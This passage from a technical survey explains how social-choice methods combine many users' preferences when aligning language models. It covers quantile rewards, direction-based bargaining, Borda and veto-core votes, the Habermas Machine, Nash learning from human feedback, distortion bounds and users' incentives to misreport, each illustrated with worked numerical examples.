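*Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) puts different tasks on a common scale by ranking the N responses in a group and converting each rank to the standard normal value at quantile (rank − ½)/N. In a group of eight with no ties, the best response scores 1.53 however far its reward is above the others. GRPO instead standardises rewards by their mean and spread, so one extreme reward can shrink the differences among the rest.

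None of these language-model methods chooses one policy for many users. Poddar and colleagues model many users but train a policy that adapts to each one, while *InfAlign* and *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* work with one reward model at a time. The volume method of Alamdari and colleagues chooses a shared policy, but only in a small, known environment.

A developer could combine the methods by drawing one set of reference responses for each prompt and scoring it with every user's reward model. With 100 responses and 1,000 users, each prompt would need 100,000 scores but only 100 generated responses. Small samples would suit rules that sum users' scores better than rules that use the lowest score. Errors in the sum average out over many prompts, but the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be too low however many prompts there are.

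### Bargaining with directions

Gupta and colleagues avoid the reward scale without using a reference distribution. Their method, the Direction-based Bargaining Solution (DiBS), applies when a decision is a point x in a continuous space, such as a set of adjustable settings. Each user indicates a favourite point x_i and, for any current point, the direction d_i in which they would most like to move, expressed as an arrow of length 1. A mediator then repeatedly updates the decision:

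new x = x + α × (the sum over users of the distance from x to x_i, times d_i),

where α is the step size. Users who are further from their favourite have more influence on the next step. An order-preserving change to a user's rewards can make improvement steeper or shallower, but it doesn't change the direction of fastest improvement or the favourite point, so the outcome stays the same.

In the simplest example, two users choose a number x between 0 and 1. One has a cost of x² and the other a cost of (x − 1)², and both have a cost of 1 if they fail to agree. The product of gains, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and DiBS all select 0.5. If the first user's cost becomes x⁴, which preserves that user's ranking of the options, the product of gains selects about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule 0.62, while DiBS still selects 0.5. This result depends on the distances, because if both users' arrows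 had equal weight, they would cancel everywhere between 0 and 1 and the decision would stay wherever it started.

The mediator can estimate the directions by asking users whether they prefer one nearby point to another. Gupta and colleagues tested this with ten simulated investors who had to agree on a shared portfolio of 5 to 50 stocks. As the number of comparisons per investor at each step grew from 1 to 10,000, the results came closer to those obtained with exact directions. Portfolios with more stocks needed more comparisons. Gupta and colleagues also prove that, if the users' costs are smooth and curve upwards strongly enough, the method converges to a point where no small change benefits everybody.

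DiBS replaces the scale of users' rewards with a scale for measuring distances between decisions. If each user always wants to move straight towards their favourite point, the method selects the average of the favourites. Suppose one user wants replies of 100 words and another wants 1,000. The average is 550 words if length is measured in words, but 316 if it is measured by the logarithm of the number of words, which is just as reasonable. For a language model, distances in the space of its billions of parameters are a poor measure of differences in behaviour, because very different parameter values can produce identical responses. A developer would first have to describe the model's behaviour by a few settings, such as length and formality, and decide how large a change in formality is equivalent to a hundred-word change in length.

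## How can users vote over whole policies?

To hold a vote, a developer needs only each user's ranking of the candidate policies. The developer runs every policy on the same prompts, scores the responses with each user's reward model, and ranks the policies for that user by average score. A voting rule then combines the rankings. The rankings don't depend on the scale or zero point of a user's rewards. The zero point can even differ from prompt to prompt, because adding a constant to one prompt's rewards changes every policy's average by the same amount.

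When there are too many policies to list, Alamdari and colleagues measure them by volume, as they do for quantile scores. This gives each voting rule two versions:

| Rule | With a list of policies | With all possible policies |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Each user votes for their favourite | Each user votes for any policy that gives them their highest attainable reward |
| Approval of a top share | Each user approves a fixed number of policies at the top of their ranking | Each user approves every policy with a quantile score of at least α |
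| Borda | A policy earns a point from a user for each policy it beats | A policy's score is the sum of its quantile scores |
| Proportional veto core | A group of users can veto a share of the list that grows with the group's size | The same, with the share measured by volume |

Under the first three rules, the policy with the highest total wins. The veto core is a set of acceptable policies, so the developer still has to choose one of them.

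### Majorities and compromises

In the three-user example, user 1 ranks the policies A, B, S, C, and users 2 and 3 rank them C, B, A, S. C wins under plurality with two votes to A's one, and it beats every other policy two to one in head-to-head votes. User 1 then gets their lowest reward, 0. Choosing B instead would raise user 1's reward by 7 and lower the rewards of users 2 and 3 by 3 each, but the rankings don't include these amounts.

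Approval voting can favour a compromise. If each user approves two policies, B wins with three approvals, because it is everybody's second choice. If all lotteries are allowed, the result depends on the threshold α. When α is at most about 0.82, some policy gets all three approvals. When α is 0.9, users approve only their top tenth, and no policy gets more than two approvals. Users 2 and 3 both approve every lottery over B and C that selects C at least 13 per cent of the time, so these lotteries tie, and user 1's reward depends on how the developer breaks the tie.

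The Borda count gives B some credit for being second, but the result depends on which other policies are on the list:

| Policies on the list | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 | 3 | **4** |
| A, B, C and S | 5 | **6** | **6** |
| A, B, C, S and a slightly worse copy of S | 8 | **9** | 8 |

C wins when the list contains only the three serious candidates. Adding S produces a tie, and then adding a copy of S that everybody likes slightly less makes B the winner. Each addition gives A and B a point from all three users, but C only gets a point from users 2 and 3, because user 1 prefers even the copy to C. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies are common in text from language models, which often express one answer in many slightly different ways.

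Even when policies are measured by volume, the Borda winner depends on which alternatives are available. Over all lotteries of A, B, C and S, B wins with a Borda score of 2.48, compared with 2 for C. Without S, C wins with 2, compared with 1.7 for B.

Errors in a reward model affect a vote only if they change a user's ranking. If user 1's estimated reward for B were 6.1 instead of 7, no vote would change. If it were 5.9, S would rank above B for user 1, B's Borda score over the four policies would fall from 6 to 5, and C would win outright.

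### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed the proportional veto core in 1981 to guarantee minorities a say. A group blocks an option if all its members prefer a large enough share of the options to it. For a group with 30 per cent of the users, that share must be more than 70 per cent. The core consists of the options that no group can block.

With all four policies on the list, only B is in the core. User 1, who is a third of the users, can block C because they prefer three-quarters of the list to it, more than the required two-thirds. Users 2 and 3 can block A because they both prefer half the list to it, more than the required third. All three users together can block S because they prefer A to it. A minority's veto also depends on which policies are on the list. Without S, user 1 prefers exactly two-thirds of the options to C, which is not enough to block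 it, so C joins B in the core.

Moulin's procedure finds an option in the core by letting users take turns striking out their least favourite. With three users and four policies, one policy remains after each user has struck out one, and here it is B whatever the order. When the options form a continuum, each of the n users in turn removes just under 1/n of the total volume. In the example, the order now matters. If user 1 goes first, the procedure ends close to a lottery that selects B with 74 per cent probability and C otherwise, which gives user 1 a reward of about 5.2. If user 1 goes last, it ends close to one that selects B with 68 per cent probability and A otherwise, which gives user 1 about 8.0. Both lotteries are in the core.

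Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) show in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the core can be empty when there are infinitely many options. If for every option there is another that everyone prefers, the whole population can block every option. They therefore require a blocking group to prefer an extra share ε of the options. The core then always contains at least a share ε of all the options.

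### Finding the winner among infinitely many policies

The veto core is fairly easy to approximate, because the procedure needs only a modest number of volume calculations per user. Plurality, the simplest way to vote, is much harder to compute. Alamdari and colleagues prove this using a network of users in which each link represents a situation where the policy must favour one of the two linked users. A user's favourite policies are those that favour that user in all of their situations, so two linked users never share a favourite. Finding the plurality winner then amounts to finding the largest group of users with no links between them, a well-known hard problem. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a policy with more than roughly 1/√n of the winner's votes.

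In approval voting, a user approves a policy if it matches or beats a set fraction of all policies. The difficulty of finding a winner depends on this threshold. If it is at most 1/e (about 37 per cent), every user approves the average policy, so finding a winner is easy. If it is above 7/8, finding one is NP-hard. In the proof, each user cares about two yes-or-no decisions and approves a policy only if it makes each decision the user's way more than half the time. A policy with many approvals can therefore be converted into a definite yes or no for each decision, so finding a winner would solve the known hard problem of satisfying as many logical conditions as possible. Neither result covers thresholds between 1/e and 7/8.

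Alamdari and colleagues suspect that finding the policy with the highest Borda score is NP-hard, but they left the question open, and no later paper seems to have settled it. A user's quantile score usually rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again as their reward increases, and maximising a sum of such S-shaped curves is hard in general. Standard convex optimisation can find the winning policy if that policy puts every user on the upper, flattening part of their curve. A developer can also choose the policy with the highest minimum quantile score across users. If that minimum is q, the policy's Borda score is at least q times the best possible one.

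These results concern the worst case, and software can often still solve problems of moderate size. Alamdari and colleagues write approval and Borda as mixed-integer programs, which are linear optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Approval uses one such variable per user, equal to 1 if the user approves the policy and 0 if not. Borda uses one for each of several reward levels per user, so its answer is exact only up to rounding. In their experiment, with up to ten users, 243 situations and six actions, every rule ran in less than ten minutes. Drawing random policies to estimate the volumes took up to two hours.

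### The warehouse experiment

The experiment simulates an inspector who looks after five warehouses. Each warehouse is normal, at risk or having an incident, which gives 3^5 = 243 situations. At each step, the inspector can visit one warehouse, which returns it to normal, or do nothing. An unvisited warehouse moves from normal to at risk, or from at risk to an incident, with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8.

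Each simulated user cares about certain warehouses. A visit lowers every user's reward by 1, and an incident at a warehouse they care about lowers it by a base penalty of 100 to 250, multiplied by a personal scale. In one version of the experiment, five users each care about a different warehouse. Their scales range from 0.25 to 5, so incidents with the same base penalty can count twenty times as much for one user as for another. In the other version, ten users each care about a random selection of warehouses.

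Alamdari and colleagues compared six rules on ten random instances of each version. The egalitarian rule maximises the lowest raw reward, and max-quantile maximises the lowest quantile score. They rescaled each user's rewards to run from 0 to 1, then calculated the Nash welfare (as a geometric mean) and the Gini index, which measures inequality and is 0 when all users do equally well.

| | Gini, 5 users | Nash welfare, 5 users | Gini, 10 users | Nash welfare, 10 users |
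|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | **0.536** | 0.103 | **0.680** |
| Max-quantile | **0.019** | **0.536** | **0.063** | 0.647 |

The utilitarian sum almost ignored one of the five users, which is why its Nash welfare is low. The egalitarian rule also did poorly, because comparing raw rewards depends on their scale too. Borda came close to max-quantile, although it has no explicit protection for the worst-off user. With ten users, Borda was less equal than max-quantile but had slightly higher Nash welfare, by about as much as the uncertainty in the averages. Plurality, which is not in the table, served one randomly selected user perfectly and neglected almost everyone else.

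The large gap between the sum and the ordinal rules is partly due to the experiment's design. The researchers gave users very different scales, applied the sum to the raw rewards, and then removed the scales before measuring the results. A fairer comparison would have used the sum of rescaled rewards, or the product of users' gains over their worst policies. A rule maximising that product would have come first in the Nash welfare columns by construction. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether voting is better than bargaining. It also uses the simulated users' exact rewards, so it doesn't test how well the rules work with reward models fitted to a few noisy choices.

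### From welfare functions to votes

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried both approaches with real people, in systems that write a statement for a group to agree on. The options are statements rather than policies, but the systems combine predicted preferences in the same way.

The first system came from Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 possible consensus statements, and a reward model predicted from each person's written opinion how far they would agree with each draft. The researchers assumed "for simplicity" that these scores were comparable between people. They combined them with the formula

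W = (average of u^(1−a))^(1/(1−a)),

where u is a person's score and a is the degree of aversion to inequality. The formula gives the ordinary average when a is 0, approaches the geometric mean as a approaches 1, and approaches the lowest score as a grows without limit.

Participants preferred statements selected by the average score to those from a prompted model more than 70 per cent of the time. In a separate test, people rated their agreement with statements selected by the average, the product and the lowest score. None of the three rules did best on the measure it was meant to maximise. In the only comparison that clearly differed from chance, the least satisfied person agreed more with statements selected by the average than with those selected by the lowest predicted score. Bakker and colleagues suggest that statements with a high average already tend to please dissenters. All the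 drafts were also attempts at consensus, so the three rules may have ranked them similarly. The choice of rule could still matter for more divisive options.

Its successor, the Habermas Machine, replaces the welfare function with a vote. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that the earlier method relied on a "questionable assumption" that one person's strength of preference can be weighed against another's. That method might also have rewarded people for exaggerating.

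Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how the machine works:

1. Participants, usually five to a group, each write a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts a set of group statements.
3. A personalised reward model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner.
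5. The participants rank several statements produced in this way, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. They criticise the winner, and the machine repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, the reward model is a Bradley–Terry model fitted to people's rankings. The vote uses only the order of its scores.

The voting rule is the Schulze method. If one option beats every other head to head, it wins. Otherwise, the method compares chains of head-to-head victories, where a chain is as strong as its narrowest victory. Option x ranks above y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than the strongest chain from y to x. The researchers chose the method partly because exact copies of a statement cannot split its vote.

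In 75 groups, one member wrote a competing statement and could earn a bonus if the others preferred it. The others chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The human writers were not professional mediators, and the comparison tests the whole system, not the voting rule. Tests of the machine with parts removed are more informative, and the 2026 article reports that the simulated vote contributed most to people's support for the statements. This supports selecting among drafts by predicted preferences, but it doesn't show that the Schulze method selects better than averaging.

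The reward model's predictions also have to be about equally accurate for everyone. If the model mispredicts the preferences of people who write in a non-standard dialect, for example, it will cast the wrong votes on their behalf.

### Should a minority be able to block a statement?

The Schulze method selects C in the three-user example because C wins every head-to-head vote. Chooi and colleagues argue that a majoritarian rule like this is wrong for finding common ground. Minorities had influence in the Habermas Machine experiments. They made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and an analysis of the text gave their opinions a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But these are averages, and Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee for every group, which the proportional veto core provides.

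They also object to ignoring copies. Suppose a language model writes 99 neutral statements that everyone considers interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins under the Schulze method, however many neutral statements there are. Under the veto core, any group of more than 1 per cent of users who prefer the neutral statements can block the insult, because those make up 99 per cent of the statements. The number of copies is then evidence of how unusual the insult is. This reasoning requires users to accept the distribution of statements as neutral, whereas in the Borda example the copy of S just happened to be on the list.

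To apply the veto core to a language model, Chooi and colleagues draw a sample of statements, then repeatedly pick a user at random and delete that user's least favourite until one is left. The number of statements needed for a given precision doesn't depend on the number of users. They tested this kind of rule on six political topics, with 100 simulated voters and 100 statements per topic. Each rule was given only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. They measured the smallest slack ε at which the winning statement would be in the core. On abortion, the average was 0.0008 for a veto rule, 0.0075 for Borda, 0.011 for Schulze and 0.087 for plurality. A random statement averaged 0.061, so plurality did worse than chance, as it did on the other five topics. The veto rule's lead is unsurprising, since the test measures what the rule is designed to achieve. The more useful finding is that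 Borda, which is easy to explain and compute, came second on every topic.

Other critics question the Habermas Machine's aim or its list of options. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection by Volpe that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that people vote only after a language model has written all the candidates, which gives the model control over the agenda. They instead build fairness into the writing by searching for a statement that is as likely as possible under the language model representing the least satisfied person. They report better results for that person than the Habermas Machine achieves, but their measure is based on those models, not on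 people's own ratings. No independent group appears to have repeated the original experiments with people.

*Habermolt* (2026) keeps the Schulze method but gives each user an AI agent that ranks the candidate statements and can add one of its own if it thinks an important position is missing.

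## Does ordinary preference training already apply a voting rule?

Fitting one reward model to everyone's choices already combines their preferences, by a rule close to the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought this result to RLHF. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' choices. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave the grants out. This saves most users a few lines of reading, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

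### Why the fitted rewards follow the Borda count

For a single prompt, let D be the distribution from which the developer draws responses to compare, and let P(y over z) be the share of choices between y and z that go to y. The Borda score of y is the average of P(y over z) over responses z drawn from D.

Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give each response any reward. At the best Bradley–Terry fit, changing r(y) slightly brings no improvement, which means that

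average over z of [P(y over z) − sigmoid(r(y) − r(z))] = 0, so

Borda(y) = average over z of sigmoid(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side rises with r(y) and has the same form for every response. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher fitted reward. Halpern and colleagues give this proof and trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. The proof holds even if users disagree with each other or their pooled choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

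If each user always picks the response they like better, the Borda score is also the average of the users' quantile scores, with D as the reference distribution and ties counting as half. Ordinary training therefore averages quantile scores, although the developer never computes them, and its result depends on D just as quantile scores do. If A, B, C and S from the three-user example are responses to one prompt, B gets the highest reward when S appears in the comparisons more often than B and C do on average, and C gets it when S appears less often.

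Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda order matches the order of average rewards if users' deviations from the average are independent across responses and all follow the same well-behaved distribution. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because users differ much more about the grants than about other content.

Some developers ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Every P(y over z) is then 0 or 1, so ranking responses by their average means ranking them by how many others they beat, which is the Copeland rule. In the example, C beats three responses, B two and A one, so C wins. Adding copies of S doesn't help B.

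### Noisy choices bring the scale back

The Borda count is ordinal, but pooled training is ordinal only if users always choose the option they prefer. Suppose the three users choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the rewards in the original table. User 1 then picks B over S only 73 per cent of the time. Averaged over all users and the three alternatives to each option, C wins 65.6 per cent of comparisons and B wins 64.2 per cent. If user 1's rewards were three times as large, they would choose more consistently, B's share would rise to 66.1 per cent, and B would get the highest reward.

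Scale matters less in ordinary preference training than in a sum of rewards, because nobody can pick a response more than 100 per cent of the time. Aouad and colleagues consider a population in which 70 per cent of users prefer one response by 1 and the other 30 per cent prefer the alternative by a larger amount. The pooled fit ranks the majority's response first even if that amount is 1,000. They propose choosing the reward model that contradicts the fewest recorded choices. This recovers the order of average rewards if users' deviations from the average are symmetric, which they aren't in the 70/30 example. In a simulation with language-model personas, the method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent.

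A developer with per-user reward models can avoid the problem by ranking the responses for each user and counting the rankings, as in the votes over whole policies.

### Near-duplicate responses

Pooled training inherits the Borda count's sensitivity to near-copies of an option. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that adding a response almost identical to an existing one can substantially change the rewards from a standard fit. To fix this, they weight each response by the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the data. Two near-copies then split roughly the weight that one would have alone.

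One experiment tested this with descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, which also played three types of reader who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions that mentioned romance had the highest average reward, but adding near-duplicates gave the highest average to those that mentioned art. With the weighted fit, adding near-duplicates hardly changed the averages. The experiment used one prompt and simulated readers, so it doesn't show how often duplicates affect real reward models.

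The remedy also requires a measure of distance between responses, and the proof assumes that users give similar rewards to responses that are close together. "Take these tablets with alcohol" and "Never take these tablets with alcohol" differ by one word, so a measure based on wording could treat them as near-copies. In the three-user example, weighting cancels the effect of copying S but doesn't determine how much S itself should count. If A, B and C have equal weights, B wins when S has more weight than each of them, and C wins when S has less. The weights depend on which responses the developer considers possible and how the developer measures the distances between them.

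### Reversing a unanimous preference

If everybody prefers one response to another, the preferred response has a higher Borda score, so an unrestricted fit also gives it a higher reward. Real reward models are restricted because they compute every reward from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Luise Ge and others showing that a reward model that is linear in fixed features can reverse a unanimous preference. The theorem holds for a wide class of training losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

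A small example shows how. Two users like longer answers and a third likes shorter ones. All three care slightly about links, and prefer an answer with more links if the length is the same. They compare four answers:

| | Words | Links | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 200 | 0 | 0.432 |
| Medium with a link | 200 | 1 | 0.418 |
| Long | 400 | 20 | 1.02 |

The reward model has only two weights, one for length and one for links. Longer answers always win by two votes to one, whether the difference is 100 words or 300, so a length weight that fits the smaller differences predicts too much support for the long answer. The fit corrects this by giving links a small negative weight, because the long answer has so many of them. The medium answer with a link therefore gets a lower reward than the medium answer without one, although all three users prefer the answer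 with the link.

Developers often train the features along with the weights, which makes the reward model more flexible. Later work extends the theorem to some richer models, but neither result shows how often these reversals happen in practice.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A single reward model has to rank all the responses, even when majority preferences form a cycle. For example, if three people rank the responses xyz, yzx and zxy, majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. A *maximal lottery* avoids breaking the cycle arbitrarily. It picks a response at random, with probabilities chosen so that, on average, people prefer its response to any other lottery's at least half the time. In this example, it picks each response with probability 1/3.

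Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which applies the same idea to training. The developer fits a model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer, then trains a policy to win these comparisons against other policies, often earlier versions of itself. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither of two competing policies can raise its win rate by changing alone. With one prompt, a short list of responses and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery.

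Nash learning is unrelated to Nash welfare, since it uses no baseline and does not multiply gains. In the three-user example, Nash learning selects C with certainty because C wins every head-to-head vote. Under the product of gains over S, C is excluded because it leaves user 1 worse off than under S.

Noisy choices affect this method too. If distraction shrank the fitted rewards of users 2 and 3 to a third of their size, these users would pick C over B only 73 per cent of the time. C would then win 49 per cent of all comparisons with B, and Nash learning would select B.

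When one response beats all the others, drawing more samples from a model trained with Nash learning adds nothing. In the three-user example, two draws would both be C, whereas offering A and C would give every user their favourite. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study systems that generate k responses and let the user choose. They prove that, for any k, there are cases where Nash learning can't guarantee beating a rival's single response much more than half the time. The best possible guarantee is k/(k + 1), or two-thirds with two responses. They achieve it by training on a game between k + 1 policies, each trying to produce a response the user prefers to all the others.

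For the two-player game to represent supporters proportionally, C would have to appear two-thirds of the time and A one-third. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that changing the payoffs to a smooth function of the pairwise shares cannot guarantee an equilibrium that matches such a target in general.

### Giving each favourite its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, pursue that proportional outcome without a game. They point out that if 51 per cent of people prefer one response and 49 per cent prefer another, both standard methods always give the first, and a tiny shift in opinion reverses the result. They want a rule to satisfy four axioms:

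- *Monotonicity*: moving a response up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability.
- *Pareto efficiency*: the rule favours a response that everybody prefers.
- *Proportional alignment*: each response's probability is at least some positive fraction α of the share of people who like it best.
- *Bounded manipulability*: the size of a group limits how likely it can make its favourite by misreporting.

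The random dictator meets all four, but it needs everyone's first choice, which pairwise shares don't reveal. In the three-user example, all the shares would stay the same if user 1 preferred B to A and user 2 preferred A to B, but B rather than A would then be somebody's favourite.

The shares do limit how many users can have a given favourite. A response that gets only a third of the choices against some opponent can't be the favourite of more than a third of the users. Kim and colleagues therefore make each response's probability proportional to its lowest share against any opponent. In the example, the lowest shares are 1/3 for A, 1/3 for B, 2/3 for C and 0 for S, so the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 0. The expected reward is 4.25 for user 1 and 7.75 each for users 2 and 3. A and C each get three-quarters of their proportional share. B gets the rest because the shares don't rule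 it out as a favourite, not because it is everybody's second choice.

No rule can both meet the proportionality axiom and always select a response that beats every other one. Kim and colleagues add a setting that gradually shifts their rule towards selecting such a response. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The proportional version won 60 per cent of comparisons with a randomly chosen film, and its α was 0.49. RLHF and Nash learning won 78 and 77 per cent, but their α was 0 because they never recommended some people's favourites.

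The differences were smaller when they fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model on general instructions. For preferences about style, α was 0.50 with their rule and 0.38 with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF that trains on the comparisons directly. For preferences about the level of expertise, α was 0.14 with their rule and 0.13 with DPO. A language model generated the comparisons and classified the responses, so these figures don't measure how well either method serves real people.

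### How much of the best possible sum is lost?

*Distortion* measures how far a rule can fall short of the utilitarian sum when it sees only comparisons. It is the largest possible ratio between the best attainable sum and the sum that the rule achieves, so 1 is perfect. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for pooled training. They assume that every user's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that a user picks y over z with probability sigmoid(β(r(y) − r(z))), where β describes how consistently people choose and is the same for everybody. With unlimited comparisons, the distortion of Nash learning is

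(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. For reward learning without a penalty for drift, they prove an upper bound equal to the square of this expression. They also show that its distortion grows at least as fast as β, so its true growth lies somewhere between linear and quadratic.

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Reward learning, at most |
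|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

More consistent choices make the guarantee worse, because users who almost never err reveal little more than an order.

In Nash learning, the trained policy wins at least half its comparisons with the policy that has the highest sum. For rewards between 0 and 1, the sigmoid curve lies between two straight lines, so this win rate limits how far apart the two policies' average rewards can be. The ratio of the lines' slopes gives the formula for the upper bound.

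No method can guarantee less distortion if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose β is 10, and one user in 21 values response a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 20 value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Users then split almost exactly evenly between any two responses, so a can't be distinguished from the others in the data, but its average reward is five times that of any other response. With more comparisons per user, a method could in principle find a by using which choices came from the same person, but the usual voting rules don't use that information.

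When training limits how far the model can drift from the starting model, the distortion of reward learning can grow exponentially with β. If most comparisons involve a response that the starting model rarely gives, the fitted rewards may be inaccurate for the responses the developer can actually choose among. Nash learning's distortion bound still holds, measured against the best policy within the same limit.

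These guarantees apply to the whole population, and a subgroup can do much worse. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the bound to every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. They tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.12 when everyone got a coffee at random. But the method gives different groups different lotteries, so it is partly personalisation and not a way to choose one shared policy.

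Distortion also requires a common scale, which ordinal rules were meant to avoid. Each user's rewards must lie between 0 and 1 but don't have to fill that range, so someone whose rewards run from 0 to 0.1 counts as caring little. Using the same β for everybody assumes that people who choose more consistently care more, which isn't true of Ana and Ben. In the three-user example, Nash learning selects C, whose rewards sum to 20, when B's sum to 21, a ratio of 1.05. If user 1's rewards were three times as large, A's would sum to 38 and C's still to 20, a ratio of 1.9. Every user ranks the policies the same way in both versions, and dividing all the rewards by 30 brings both within the limits of 0 and 1.

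## Can a user gain by misreporting preferences?

Under the utilitarian sum, a user can get their preferred option selected by exaggerating. If user 1 multiplies all their rewards by ten, the sums become 108 for A, 84 for B and 20 for C. A then wins instead of B, and user 1's true reward rises from 7 to 10. User 2 can get C selected in the same way, and if both exaggerate, the result depends on who uses the larger multiplier. Under a scale-invariant rule, multiplying one's rewards like this doesn't change the result.

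People who only compare responses can still exaggerate their preferences by choosing more consistently. Ben, for example, could triple his fitted rewards by choosing as consistently as Ana. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating also helps a user under ordinary pooled training, if the trained model chooses between two responses with the probabilities that the fit predicts. In that case, a user always gains by answering as if their rewards were larger, however much they already exaggerate.

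### Lies that still pay

A user can also change the order of their rewards, or the relative sizes of the gaps between them, and scale invariance gives no protection against that. B wins the Borda count when the list includes the slightly worse copy of S. Suppose user 2 reports the ranking C, S, copy of S, B, A instead of the honest C, B, A, S, copy of S:

| | A | B | C | S | Copy of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
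| Everyone honest | 8 | **9** | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| User 2 lies | 6 | 7 | **8** | 6 | 3 |
| Users 2 and 3 lie | 4 | 5 | **8** | **8** | 5 |
| All three lie | 4 | 3 | 8 | **9** | 6 |

C wins by 8 points to 7, and user 2 gets 10 instead of 7. But the lie is risky. If user 3 lies in the same way, S ties with C, although users 2 and 3 both like S much less than B. If user 1 also moves S and its copy above B, reporting A, S, copy of S, B, C, then S wins, although every user prefers both A and B to S.

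The product of gains has a similar weakness. Suppose the developer measures gains from each user's worst policy and doesn't use lotteries. B wins with a product of 343 to A's 160. If user 1 reports a reward of 2 for B instead of 7, B's product falls to 98, so A wins and user 1 gets 10 instead of 7. Multiplying all of user 1's reported rewards by a positive number doesn't change this result, because it preserves the false ratios between them.

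If the developer does allow lotteries, the same lie backfires. B now looks so bad for user 1 that the rule picks A with probability 5/9 and C with probability 4/9, and user 1's true expected reward falls to 5.6. A smaller lie still works. If user 1 reports 5.1 for B, the rule picks A with a probability of 8 per cent and B otherwise, which gives user 1 a true expected reward of 7.25. User 1 has to know the other users' rewards fairly well to find the right size of lie.

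When the developer measures gains from a baseline, users can also misreport their reward for that baseline. Suppose the baseline is the current model, S, again without lotteries. The product of gains is 64 for A and 49 for B, so A wins. If user 2 reports a reward of 3 for S instead of 0, the products become 16 for A and 28 for B, so B wins and user 2 gets 7 instead of 4. User 2 could also exclude A altogether by claiming that it is worse than S.

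### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is *strategyproof* if no user can do better by misreporting, whatever the other users report. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that if a voting rule involves no chance, accepts every possible ranking and allows at least three options to win, it is strategyproof only if one user is a dictator. A dictator is a user whose favourite among the options that can win always wins.

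The theorem is about rankings, but a rule can't avoid it by using the sizes of rewards. Suppose user 1 could submit two sets of rewards with the same ranking, and the first led to A and the second to B. Say both rank A above B. User 1 would then submit the first set even if the second were true. A strategyproof rule without lotteries can therefore depend only on the rankings, so the theorem applies to it.

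A fairer rule, the random dictator, chooses a user at random and follows that user's preferences. Gibbard showed in 1977 that this rule is strategyproof and always selects a unanimous favourite, as long as each user's chance of being chosen is fixed in advance. No other kind of rule based on rankings has both properties if users may rank the options in any order.

Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that a result like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem holds for their votes over policies. They add that manipulation would be difficult if the developer infers rewards from how people act, because a user would have to behave so that the inferred rewards produce a ranking of policies that, combined with everyone else's, leads to a better policy for that user. This argument is good when the developer observes ordinary behaviour, since behaving misleadingly may itself leave the user worse off. It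 is weaker for pairwise comparisons, where user 2 can lower B in the Borda count just by recognising the kind of response that B would give and rejecting it every time.

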